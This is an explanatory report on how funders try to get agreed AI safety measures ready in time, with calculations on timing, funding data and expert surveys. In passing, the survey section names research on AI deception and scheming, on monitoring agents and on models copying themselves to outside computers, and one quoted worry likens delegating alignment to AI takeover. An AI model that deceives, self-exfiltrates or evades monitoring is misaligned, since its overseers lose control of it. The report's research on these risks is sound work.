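# How funders try to get agreed AI safety measures ready in time

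## What it means for agreed safety work to arrive too late

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from people who misuse AI systems, thieves who copy them, and systems that act against their operators' wishes. Much of this work is unprofitable. Charitable foundations have long funded a large share of the work done outside AI companies, and governments and the companies themselves now contribute too. Some protective measures already have the support of most people who have looked into them, but nobody is building them quickly, and they will probably be ready only after the world needs them. A funder who spots such a measure early can try to get it ready sooner.

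The problem is urgent because transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is approaching. Nobody knows when it will come. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, wrote in September 2026 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that many experts now think it may arrive sooner than they had expected, potentially within the next few years. A project that takes years may therefore not be finished in time.

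### Why safety work goes unfunded

Safety work can go unfunded because nobody has thought of it yet. A funder can do little about this except pay people to look for ideas. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, offers a $1,000 bounty for each new project idea it publishes.

Other proposals lack funding because informed people disagree about whether they would do good or harm, and a bigger budget would not settle that disagreement. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely effects were "in live debate", according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what.

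Other measures will be late even though informed people endorse them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, grantmakers at Coefficient Giving wrote that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Their examples included gaps in information security for AI. Funders can hope that money, staff and an early start will get these measures ready in time, since nobody has to discover anything or win an argument first.

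Evidence can turn a disputed proposal into an agreed one, and people who agree on a goal may still disagree about how to reach it. For example, they may agree that AI companies should guard their systems better but disagree about who should pay.

### The basic terms, and a flood barrier that came late

An *agreed measure* is a safety measure that most informed people want in place, even if they disagree about how soon AI will become transformative, how dangerous it is, or how far governments should regulate it. The leading example is security for highly capable AI systems. A trained model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called its *model weights*, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control and someone who thinks that fear is overblown but distrusts foreign intelligence services can both want to keep the weights from being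 stolen.

Wide support does not ensure that something gets built on time, as Venice's flood barrier shows. In 2003 builders began work on the barrier, which has 78 gates that operators can raise to shut high tides out of the Venetian lagoon. It should have been working by 2011, according to Inquirer News' *Historic flooding highlights Venice’s vulnerability*. It still was not working in November 2019, after at least 5 billion euros of public spending, when the second-worst flood on record did damage worth hundreds of millions of euros. The mayor and the regional president both blamed the lack of a working barrier, according to The Local's *What happened to Venice's planned flood barriers?* (2019). Operators first raised the gates against a high tide in October 2020. City officials had forecast a tide of 130 centimetres, compared with 187 in the 2019 flood, but the water in the city reached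 only 70, the World Economic Forum (2020) reported.

The *need date* is the uncertain date from which the absence of a measure could allow serious harm. For the Venetian barrier, this report takes it to be November 2019. The *timing gap* is how long after the need date a late measure arrives, in this case about eleven months. The *default arrival date* is when a measure would be ready if no funder acted to speed it up. No funder sped up the barrier, so its default arrival date is the date it actually arrived, October 2020. A funder who stepped in around 2015 and saved six months would not have protected the city from the November 2019 flood, but one who saved a year would have kept the water out, if the politicians were right.

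Using 2019 as the need date is slightly generous to the planners, since a severe tide could have come in any earlier winter. The planners had records of past tides, but nobody has similar records for an AI safety measure. Its need date depends on how fast models improve and what attackers do with them, so funders have to work with a range of possible dates.

*Lead time* is the calendar time a piece of work takes even when money is plentiful. Concrete has to set, new recruits have to serve out their notice, and courts need time to rule. Both lead time and a shortage of funds delayed a hurricane-protection project for New Orleans. Congress authorised the project in 1965, and its designers expected it to take about 13 years, but when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the expected completion date was 2015. Mittal's testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit office, *Army Corps of Engineers*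 (2005), attributed the delay to foundation problems, difficulty obtaining rights of way, and opposition that culminated in a 1977 court order halting parts of the project. Annual appropriations also fell over the decade before the storm, from $15–20 million to $5–7 million, which was too little to pay for new construction contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers estimated that it could spend $20 million in 2006 if it had the funds.

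A generous donor could have paid for those contracts but could not have lifted the court order. The case also shows that a measure can be ready on time and still fail, since the canal floodwalls that gave way were complete when the storm hit.

### The question of what will not get built in time

IFP chose projects for its essay collection *The Launch Sequence* (2025) by asking which of the things the United States needs to build to prepare for advanced AI "will not be built fast enough by default". It commissioned 16 proposals, some on faster science and the rest on security. The security proposals include early detection of new pathogens, automated repair of open-source software, and a sprint towards Security Level 5, a standard of protection meant to hold off the most capable states.

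When IFP called for further proposals in January 2026, it said it would consider only projects that address a market failure or a gap in policy, which rules out anything companies will build soon enough by default, for their own reasons. AI companies have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but IFP argues in the foreword to the collection that, because much of the harm would fall on the public, the risk could be far larger than what it is profitable for a company to spend on prevention. There is also no guarantee that defences will improve as fast as attacks. A model that finds flaws in software can help an intruder exploit them or an engineer patch them, and the outcome may depend a good deal on which use matures first.

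The foreword also allows for the opposite mistake of acting too soon. Proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would have been ruinously expensive in 2025, but better coding models might suddenly make it affordable. For work like this, IFP sensibly advised holding off on the main spending. In the meantime, it recommended setting up measurements that would show when to start and dealing with foreseeable slow steps, such as government procurement.

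IFP's question identifies late work, but it doesn't show whether people agree on that work, and a late agreed measure has to meet both conditions. The collection also includes proposals that have little to do with AI safety, such as a database of peptides for new antibiotics.

The concern with order is much older than current AI. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but they can influence how fast technologies arrive and potentially in what order. He therefore recommended *differential technological development*, which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For nanotechnology, he wanted defence systems in place before many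 independent powers could attack with it. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

People who accept the principle can still disagree about which technologies are protective. Bostrom himself counted superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early despite its dangers, because it could help against the other risks on his list. So funders need more than the principle to decide which technologies to speed up.

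IFP acknowledges that it draws on this line of thought and on the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" called for a broad research effort on defensive technology that avoids centralised control. It also finds the original idea incomplete, because focusing only on new risks leaves out everyone who would benefit from faster progress, especially in medicine. For agreed measures, the most important half of Bostrom's formula is the one that calls for speeding up protective technology. A funder can speed up a defence without taking a position on whether someone should slow down the threat, which is one reason people who disagree about the threat can support the same defence.

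### Who pays

Most of the philanthropic money comes from private foundations and from advisers who direct wealthy donors' giving. The table gives Manifund's rough estimates for some of the largest funders. Some money appears in more than one row because funders also give through each other.

| Funder | Background | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409m | $1bn |
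| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises major donors and runs funds | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Dustin Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |

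Governments fund research directly. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each through their joint programme, AI Forge. AI companies also contribute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, and the chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Employees of AI companies could also donate, though not every organisation would accept their money. The Astralis Foundation, for example, refuses money from the major companies and their staff.

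The source of a grant can matter as well as its size. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) notes that a group working on European policy benefits from having identifiable European funders, and that many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source.

### How budgets can grow while projects run late

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, having committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 comes from adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, which do not cover quite the same ground. By comparison, philanthropic funding to limit climate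 change came to roughly $9–15 billion in 2023, which Coefficient Giving put at about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024.

Yearly funding rose roughly sixfold in two years, but this may close fewer timing gaps than its size suggests. Most of the money went to organisations able to ask for it, and a late measure often has no organisation behind it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders launched in September 2026, describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, and finance has independent auditors. Until recently AI had no equivalent organisations, so funders could not speed up this work by expanding an existing budget.

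Funders are short of people too. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in May 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that most of this money depended on a tiny number of advisers who could find and vet projects. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. The post was a job advertisement, so its author had good reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient Giving's leadership also said in September that staff time was the main limit on its impact and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them.

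One reader of the May post, who had temporarily made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, did not believe it. He named five established organisations that could put an extra $10 million to good use, and asked how money could go unspent while they needed more. The grantmaker gave several possible reasons. An organisation may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving; it may have uses for the money that do good but fall below the funder's bar; it may have found room to grow since its last grant; or it may be waiting because nobody has time to work through the queue. Only the last two result from a shortage of staff, so the objection has some force. Some existing organisations could take more money immediately, but that helps an agreed measure only if one of them is building it.

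Even after a funder has found a founder and approved the grant, organisations need time to hire, expand and plan. For this reason, Coefficient Giving holds that resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years. Suppose a measure takes three years to build and turns out to be needed by the start of 2029. A team that begins at the start of 2026 finishes just in time, but one that begins a year later finishes a year late, however large its budget. Most of the growth in funding came in 2025 and 2026, and a measure that takes five years to build will not be ready until 2031 if work starts in 2026.

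## How to calculate what earlier arrival is worth

A grant that speeds up an agreed measure can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on when the measure is needed, as the Venetian flood barrier showed. Since nobody knows when an AI safety measure will be needed, the calculation has to cover several possible dates, each with its own probability.

### The chance of being on time, and the length of exposure

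Call the need date N, the default arrival date D, and the time a grant saves a. A measure is on time if it arrives no later than the need date. Without the grant the chance of this is P(D ≤ N). With the grant the measure arrives at D − a, so the chance of being on time rises by

P(D − a ≤ N) − P(D ≤ N).

This is the right quantity for a harm that strikes once, on a fixed date. Other harms build up for as long as protection is missing. For example, thieves get a new chance every month to steal from an AI company with weak security. For these harms, a funder wants to know the *expected exposure*, which is the average of max(0, D − N). The value being averaged is the number of years from the need date to the arrival date if the measure is late, and zero otherwise.

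Suppose a funder thinks the need date could be the start of 2028, 2030 or 2033, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that a grant would make a measure arrive a year and a half earlier. The table applies these invented numbers to three measures that differ only in their default arrival dates.

| Default arrival (start of year) | On time, no grant | On time, with grant | Exposure, no grant | Exposure, with grant |
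|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2031 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 years | 0.45 years |
| 2035 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 years | 3.2 years |

Without the grant, the measure is due in 2031, which is on time only if the need date is 2033. It has a 0.3 chance of being three years late and a 0.4 chance of being one year late, so its exposure is 1.3 years. The grant brings the measure forward to mid-2029, which is also early enough for a need date of 2030. It would then be late only if the need date is 2028. That is a 0.3 chance of being a year and a half late, so its exposure falls to 0.45 years.

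The measure due in 2027 gains nothing from arriving earlier, because it will be ready in time whichever need date is correct. The one due in 2035 moves to mid-2033, six months after the last possible need date, so its chance of being on time stays at zero. But in every case, the world goes without it for a year and a half less.

So a funder who cares about being on time should look for measures that will arrive slightly after the most likely need dates. A measure isn't a better candidate just because it will be very late. The 2035 measure needs a grant that saves at least two years, and if nobody can design one, the money does more elsewhere. When harm builds up over time, however, later measures are better candidates, because each month saved is worth a month multiplied by the chance that the need date has already passed. For a very late measure, that chance is close to one.

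The chance of being on time changes in jumps only because the example has three need dates. Finishing the 2031 measure six months earlier doesn't raise that chance, but finishing it a full year earlier raises it by 0.4. Real uncertainty is smoother, so a funder who uses a handful of scenarios should shift the dates by a few months and check whether the ranking of projects changes.

Exposure also matters for some irreversible harms. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of copying a model's weights in each unprotected year after the need date. The grant for the 2031 measure then cuts the chance of theft before protection arrives from about 12% to about 4%.

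### Adding cost and the chance of failure

A grant may save no time, so if it has a chance q of working and costs c, its expected gain per dollar is q times the gain, divided by c. If the grant for the 2031 measure costs $10 million and has an even chance of working, it adds 0.2 to the chance of being on time, or two percentage points per million dollars, and removes about 0.04 years of exposure per million. A $2 million grant with the same odds for the 2035 measure removes about 0.38 years of exposure per million, nine times as much, but adds nothing to the chance of being on time. The funder therefore has to decide how the harm would arrive before comparing prices, because that determines which gain to count.

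The funder should calculate the gain for each outcome separately and then take the average, which here is 0.2. Multiplying the year and a half by the even chance of success would instead treat the grant as a sure saving of nine months. The 2031 measure would then arrive in the spring of 2030, just too late for the 2030 need date, and the gain would appear to be zero. If the default date is uncertain, the funder should also calculate the gain for each possible date before averaging.

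The calculation needs three further adjustments. Measures guard against harms of different sizes, so the funder has to multiply the gain by the harm at stake. The default date has to account for what other funders would do anyway, or the funder will take credit for time that someone else would have saved. A grant can also delay a measure, for instance by drawing engineers away from a better team working on the same problem, in which case *a* is negative.

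### What earlier writers worked out about timing

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) does the most good. His article for the Global Priorities Project gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer may later learn that another risk was more pressing, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

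But Ord also gave several reasons to start early. Correcting a large effort that is heading the wrong way helps more if it happens early, and skills acquired early stay useful for longer. Early work can also recruit more workers, so an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of labour later. Some work also has what he called serial depth, meaning that its stages must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least certain about this factor, since the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He advised spending more of the next decade on steering and growth, and leaving more of the direct research to later decades.

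That advice rested on having 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI. Ord took the figure from a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. The decade he reserved for groundwork has now passed, and many experts think transformative AI could be only a few years off. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for agreed measures, because wide agreement about what to build greatly reduces the risk of building the wrong thing, while serial depth matters a great deal for them. Ord's reasons therefore now favour direct work on these measures, but not betting on a single date. Ord argues in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that the evidence is too thin for anyone to be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work among themselves.

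A year after Ord's article, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, showed why early need dates deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them. If AI arrives late, many people will have had time to work on safety. If it arrives early, only those already at work can help, so each of them supplies a larger share of the total effort. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten, and that the chance of solving it therefore rises with the logarithm of the resources spent. On that assumption an extra unit of work is worth 1/x, where x is everything people will have spent by the time they need the solution. He then compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at the 50 years after that ("later"):

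value of soon work ÷ value of later work = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon).

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total resources the problem will have received. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the less likely, early scenario came out about three times as valuable. The estimates varied enormously, and the product is 0.12 with the lowest figures and 153 with the highest.

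Cotton-Barratt also built a model that leans the other way, in which work done today attracts further work for as long as the field keeps growing. The total spent by the deadline then no longer affects the result, which depends instead on the ratio between the amounts of work each problem has received so far. That ratio had a median of 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes later work about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

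His "soon" ran to 2035, and almost everyone he knew of at the time thought "later" was much more likely. Someone who now thinks the two equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1, and with the other medians unchanged, the results would be 15 and 3, both in favour of "soon". The advantage is now smaller than that, because funders have since put far more money into preparing for early AI. The reasoning still applies to the choice among need dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033. A grant that can get a measure ready in time for a 2028 need date is worth more than the 0.3 implies, because few people will get another chance to help with that case.

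### How fast to spend a fixed pot of money

Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt worked out how much a funder should spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, did so for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. They imagined one funder who controls all the money meant for AI safety. Each year this funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. If M is the capital, r the rate of return, and x_R and x_I the yearly spending on research and influence, then

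dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I.

Spending builds up stocks of research and influence, which together make up preparedness. The chance Q(t) that AGI goes well if it arrives at time t rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at t, and the last factor allows a 2% yearly chance that some other catastrophe makes the work useless.

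Cook and Corlouer found that the best plan usually spent 5% to 35% of capital a year during the 2020s, when funders were spending at most 3%. The expected AGI date made the biggest difference. The best rate was roughly 25% to 35% with a median date of 2030, and about 5% to 15% with a median of 2050. With the 2030 median, the best plan did 12% to 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year, depending on how hard Cook and Corlouer assumed safety to be.

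Even when investments earn high returns, a funder does better to spread its spending over several years than to hoard money, partly because spending a lot at once is wasteful. Cook estimates that doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's research progress. But because of the S-shaped curve, a poor funder may do better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, while a rich one should spend enough to reach it immediately.

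Several of the model's inputs are out of date. It starts with $4 billion for AI safety, a share of an estimated $32 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of the $32 billion was the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the model appeared. Cook used the same total to estimate that capital was growing by 20% a year. Without Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, the growth would have been about 6% or 7%. The median AGI date on the forecasting site Metaculus was then 2040, so the model's results for 2030 are now more relevant. The model also has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each of his estimates and "sometimes no more". The broad conclusion that short timelines call for fast spending is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

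By one estimate, planning for a late date and being wrong also loses about twice as much expected value as planning for an early date and being wrong. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated that a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines, then switched to short ones and changed plans, would gain 40% in expected value. A funder who made the opposite correction would gain 20%.

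A commenter on a forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* pointed out that the heaviest spending came after the most likely arrival date, and wondered whether this refuted the model. This result can follow from the assumptions if money grows quickly enough, but a funder who has to meet a need date should be wary of it. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* lets donors change their spending only once a decade, which is too coarse to distinguish 2028 from 2033.

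Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was probably that it gave almost no role to research outside the funder's control. They suggested a different approach, in which spending speeds up progress that would happen anyway. The calculation with D and a applies that approach to one measure at a time. Unlike the spending model, it also accounts for lead time, which matters a great deal in the arguments for waiting.

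### Waiting until donors are richer

Philanthropy will probably have far more money in a few years. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and noted that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Donors could also invest the money they already have. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that someone who takes transformative AI seriously should expect to multiply an investment by perhaps 10 to 100 times. They think philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the research and progress becomes extremely fast. They presented this as early work, in an informal conversation.

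The dispute is over what the larger sum would buy. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replied that most future donors who expect transformative AI already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow just as fast. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $10 billion might join a flow of $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share would fall from 50% to 1%. Treating a gift's impact as proportional to its share of total funding is crude, but it follows from Cotton-Barratt's assumption that an extra dollar is worth 1/x when total funding is x.

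Cook's estimate of diminishing returns supports the same conclusion. If doubling a year's research spending produces 23% more progress, multiplying it by ten only doubles progress, and by a hundred only quadruples it. MacAskill and Davidson respond that returns diminish largely because good staff are hard to hire, and they expect AI that can replace human workers to remove that obstacle. How much a donor should save therefore depends heavily on whether money will soon be able to buy large amounts of labour.

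A simpler objection applies to agreed measures. If a grant goes out at time t and the work has a lead time of L, the measure cannot arrive before t + L, so the time saved cannot exceed D − t − L. Suppose the measure due in 2031 has a lead time of two and a half years. A grant at the start of 2027 can save at most a year and a half, which is the saving in the table. A grant a year later can save at most six months. The measure would then arrive in mid-2030, its chance of being on time would stay at 0.3, and the reduction in exposure would drop from 0.85 years to 0.35. From mid-2028 onward, a grant of any size would be too late to bring the date forward.

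MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might spend about 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N put the figure at 30–50%. She added that organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and that funders need practice at giving. MacAskill partly agrees, and favours spending now on whatever would let a donor give faster and better at the crucial time. He also worries that his argument may fail if good philanthropy depends on lessons that people can only learn one after another in the real world. Forethought also lists the risk that donors' values will drift while they save, and considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

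Some of the disagreement is about values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that money given late would achieve little, because by then people would either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funds. Carol N attributed his disagreement with MacAskill to MacAskill's belief that the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in quality, so steering towards the best of them could matter more than preventing extinction. That belief gives donors a reason to save, but it gives them little reason to delay funding security, which is mainly valuable for preventing disasters that could come before or during the explosion.

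Other writers have moved towards giving early. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman considered donating from savings in December 2025 because Anthropic's staff might soon fund the same causes and make each further dollar less useful. *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, a 2026 post, withdraws its author's earlier suggestion to save, because donors will soon have funded many of the best opportunities.

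Some money is still worth keeping in reserve. Cook and Corlouer tested a "fire alarm", a sign of AGI's imminent arrival that lets a funder spend quickly. When the funder could spend 10% of its money in the final six months, the plan did 36% better than one without an alarm. Having an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so it isn't a reason to spend more slowly now.

### Leaving the work to later AI

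The other argument for waiting is that AI will soon do the work more cheaply than people can, which is right for some work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to find drugs far faster, paying people to search for candidates by hand helps only until the AI arrives and its output far exceeds theirs. IFP used the same reasoning when it advised delaying the main spending on provably secure software.

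Whether it holds for a particular measure depends on which steps AI can shorten. Suppose AI becomes able to design a security system at the start of 2029, and building, testing and official approval take another two years, so the measure arrives by default in 2031. If a funder pays engineers to finish the design three months before AI could, the measure arrives in late 2030, which is still too late to change its chance of being on time. Suppose instead that a grant pays for sites, equipment and approvals in advance, so that only six months of work remain once the design exists. The measure then arrives in mid-2029, and its chance of being on time rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Money today may therefore be best spent on the steps that AI will not speed up.

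Faster AI progress does not justify waiting for AI to help with a defence, because it also brings forward the date when the defence is needed. If AI becomes able to help at about the same time as it becomes dangerous without the defence, the measure will be late by however long the remaining human and physical steps take, whether AI reaches that point in 2028 or 2033. Waiting works only if helpful AI arrives well before dangerous AI, or if hardly any slow steps remain.

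*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes when people cannot leave a problem to superintelligence. Some dangers come before any AI that can manage them. For instance, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more capable AI that might have restored the balance of power. Some opportunities close early, such as the chance to shape the rules on autonomous weapons while governments are still writing them. Some work, such as negotiating treaties and teaching officials what they will need to know, takes years however good the advice is.

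Security for AI systems has the same ordering problem. Stronger AI may be very good at designing protection for model weights, but at least some protection has to be in place before a developer puts that AI to work, because a later defence can't recover weights that thieves have already copied. Carol N raised a related worry about alignment, the effort to make AI act as its operators intend. She thought that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment was close to letting AI take over.

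Funders can also make the AI help arrive earlier by paying for the data a specialised model needs, for well-defined problems to give it, and for changes to procurement rules that keep officials from using current systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that gaining even a few months this way could be enormously useful when events are moving fast, and might mean the help arrives before the danger it is meant to address. The time gained is another saving of a in the same calculation, with the same need dates and the same limit set by lead time.

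## How funders tell what is agreed and what will be late

Before a funder can estimate the value of having a safety measure ready earlier, someone has to judge whether informed people agree on the measure and when it would be ready without help. Surveys and consensus documents give evidence of agreement. The date has to be estimated task by task, and a mistake in that estimate can lead the funder to choose the wrong grant.

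### What 53 experts thought $10 million could do

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 research areas in *Expert Survey*, a paper written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the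 area's underlying challenges. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the five areas with the highest promise, followed by four security areas that scored much lower.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
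| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Confidential computing (hardware that shields weights even while a chip is using them) | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
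| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Respondents rated the four security areas about as important as the top-ranked areas, but less tractable. O'Brien and colleagues count eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, although their table lists nine. Six of the nine are security areas: the four above, stopping models from copying themselves to outside computers, and detecting tampered models or training data. The other three concern how models reason, how to get them to reveal what they know, and how to train strong systems with the help of weaker ones. O'Brien and colleagues think work in these areas probably needs larger programmes lasting several years.

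A funder looking for late measures should therefore be wary of the promise score. Work with a long lead time can't show much after two years, so it scores low even though the long lead time is what makes an early start valuable. The importance column is better evidence of agreement, and a low tractability score is a hint that the work is slow, expensive or both. The $10 million in the question is also out of date. It was a realistic grant for a whole research area in early 2025, but Coefficient Giving committed 35 times as much in August 2026 alone.

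Each score comes from very few people. Only three rated the importance of the top area, all giving it 5, and it would have dropped to sixth place if one of them had answered 3. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking, including everything under fairness, privacy and accountability, because too few people rated them. They report a response rate of 10.6%, though 53 out of 515 is 10.3%. Respondents chose which areas to rate and may have favoured their own, which nobody can check because the survey was anonymous. They also answered before most of 2025's progress. All but one of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable, so they agreed that something was worth funding, but not necessarily on what to fund.

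An average can also hide disagreement. Datacentre security and evaluation methodology both scored 4.14 for importance. The 14 people who rated evaluation methodology gave similar answers, with a variance of 0.44. For datacentre security, the variance was 2.14 among seven people. Either five of them must have strongly agreed that it matters and two disagreed, or four strongly agreed, two agreed and one strongly disagreed. They were more evenly split on whether $10 million would help. Across both questions, raters disagreed more about only two of the 76 ranked areas. So some specialists dissent even on security, the leading example of an agreed measure, though at least five of these seven thought it important.

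### What other methods add

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI security work separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, with confidential computing fourth and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. A shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for testing AI systems with simulated attacks. The rest of the cost-effectiveness top five are playbooks, frameworks and threat models, which are much faster to write than hardware is to build. As with the promise score, a funder who relied on the cost-effectiveness ranking would tend to skip the slow work.

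Expertise and commercial interest are hard to separate in this field. Three of the authors work at Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, including the specifications for simulated attacks. RAND, the research organisation that employs some of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

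A text that rivals are willing to sign is better evidence of agreement than an average of four ratings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) was revised through several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei and staff of government safety institutes. As a result of that breadth, its list of priorities is long, is in no strict order and leaves out policy research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had a similar number of contributors and gives even less advice. Its 220 pages make no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio told Transformer that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. That helps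 a funder estimate when a defence will be needed, but not what the defence should be.

People who are equally afraid of a danger such as AI-assisted cyberattacks may still want to fund quite different measures against it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about dangers using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons in between. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions, where a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", they judged that five risks still exceeded 10%. A funder can use such figures to weight measures by the harm at stake, but not to tell which measures the experts agree on,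 because they rated risks.

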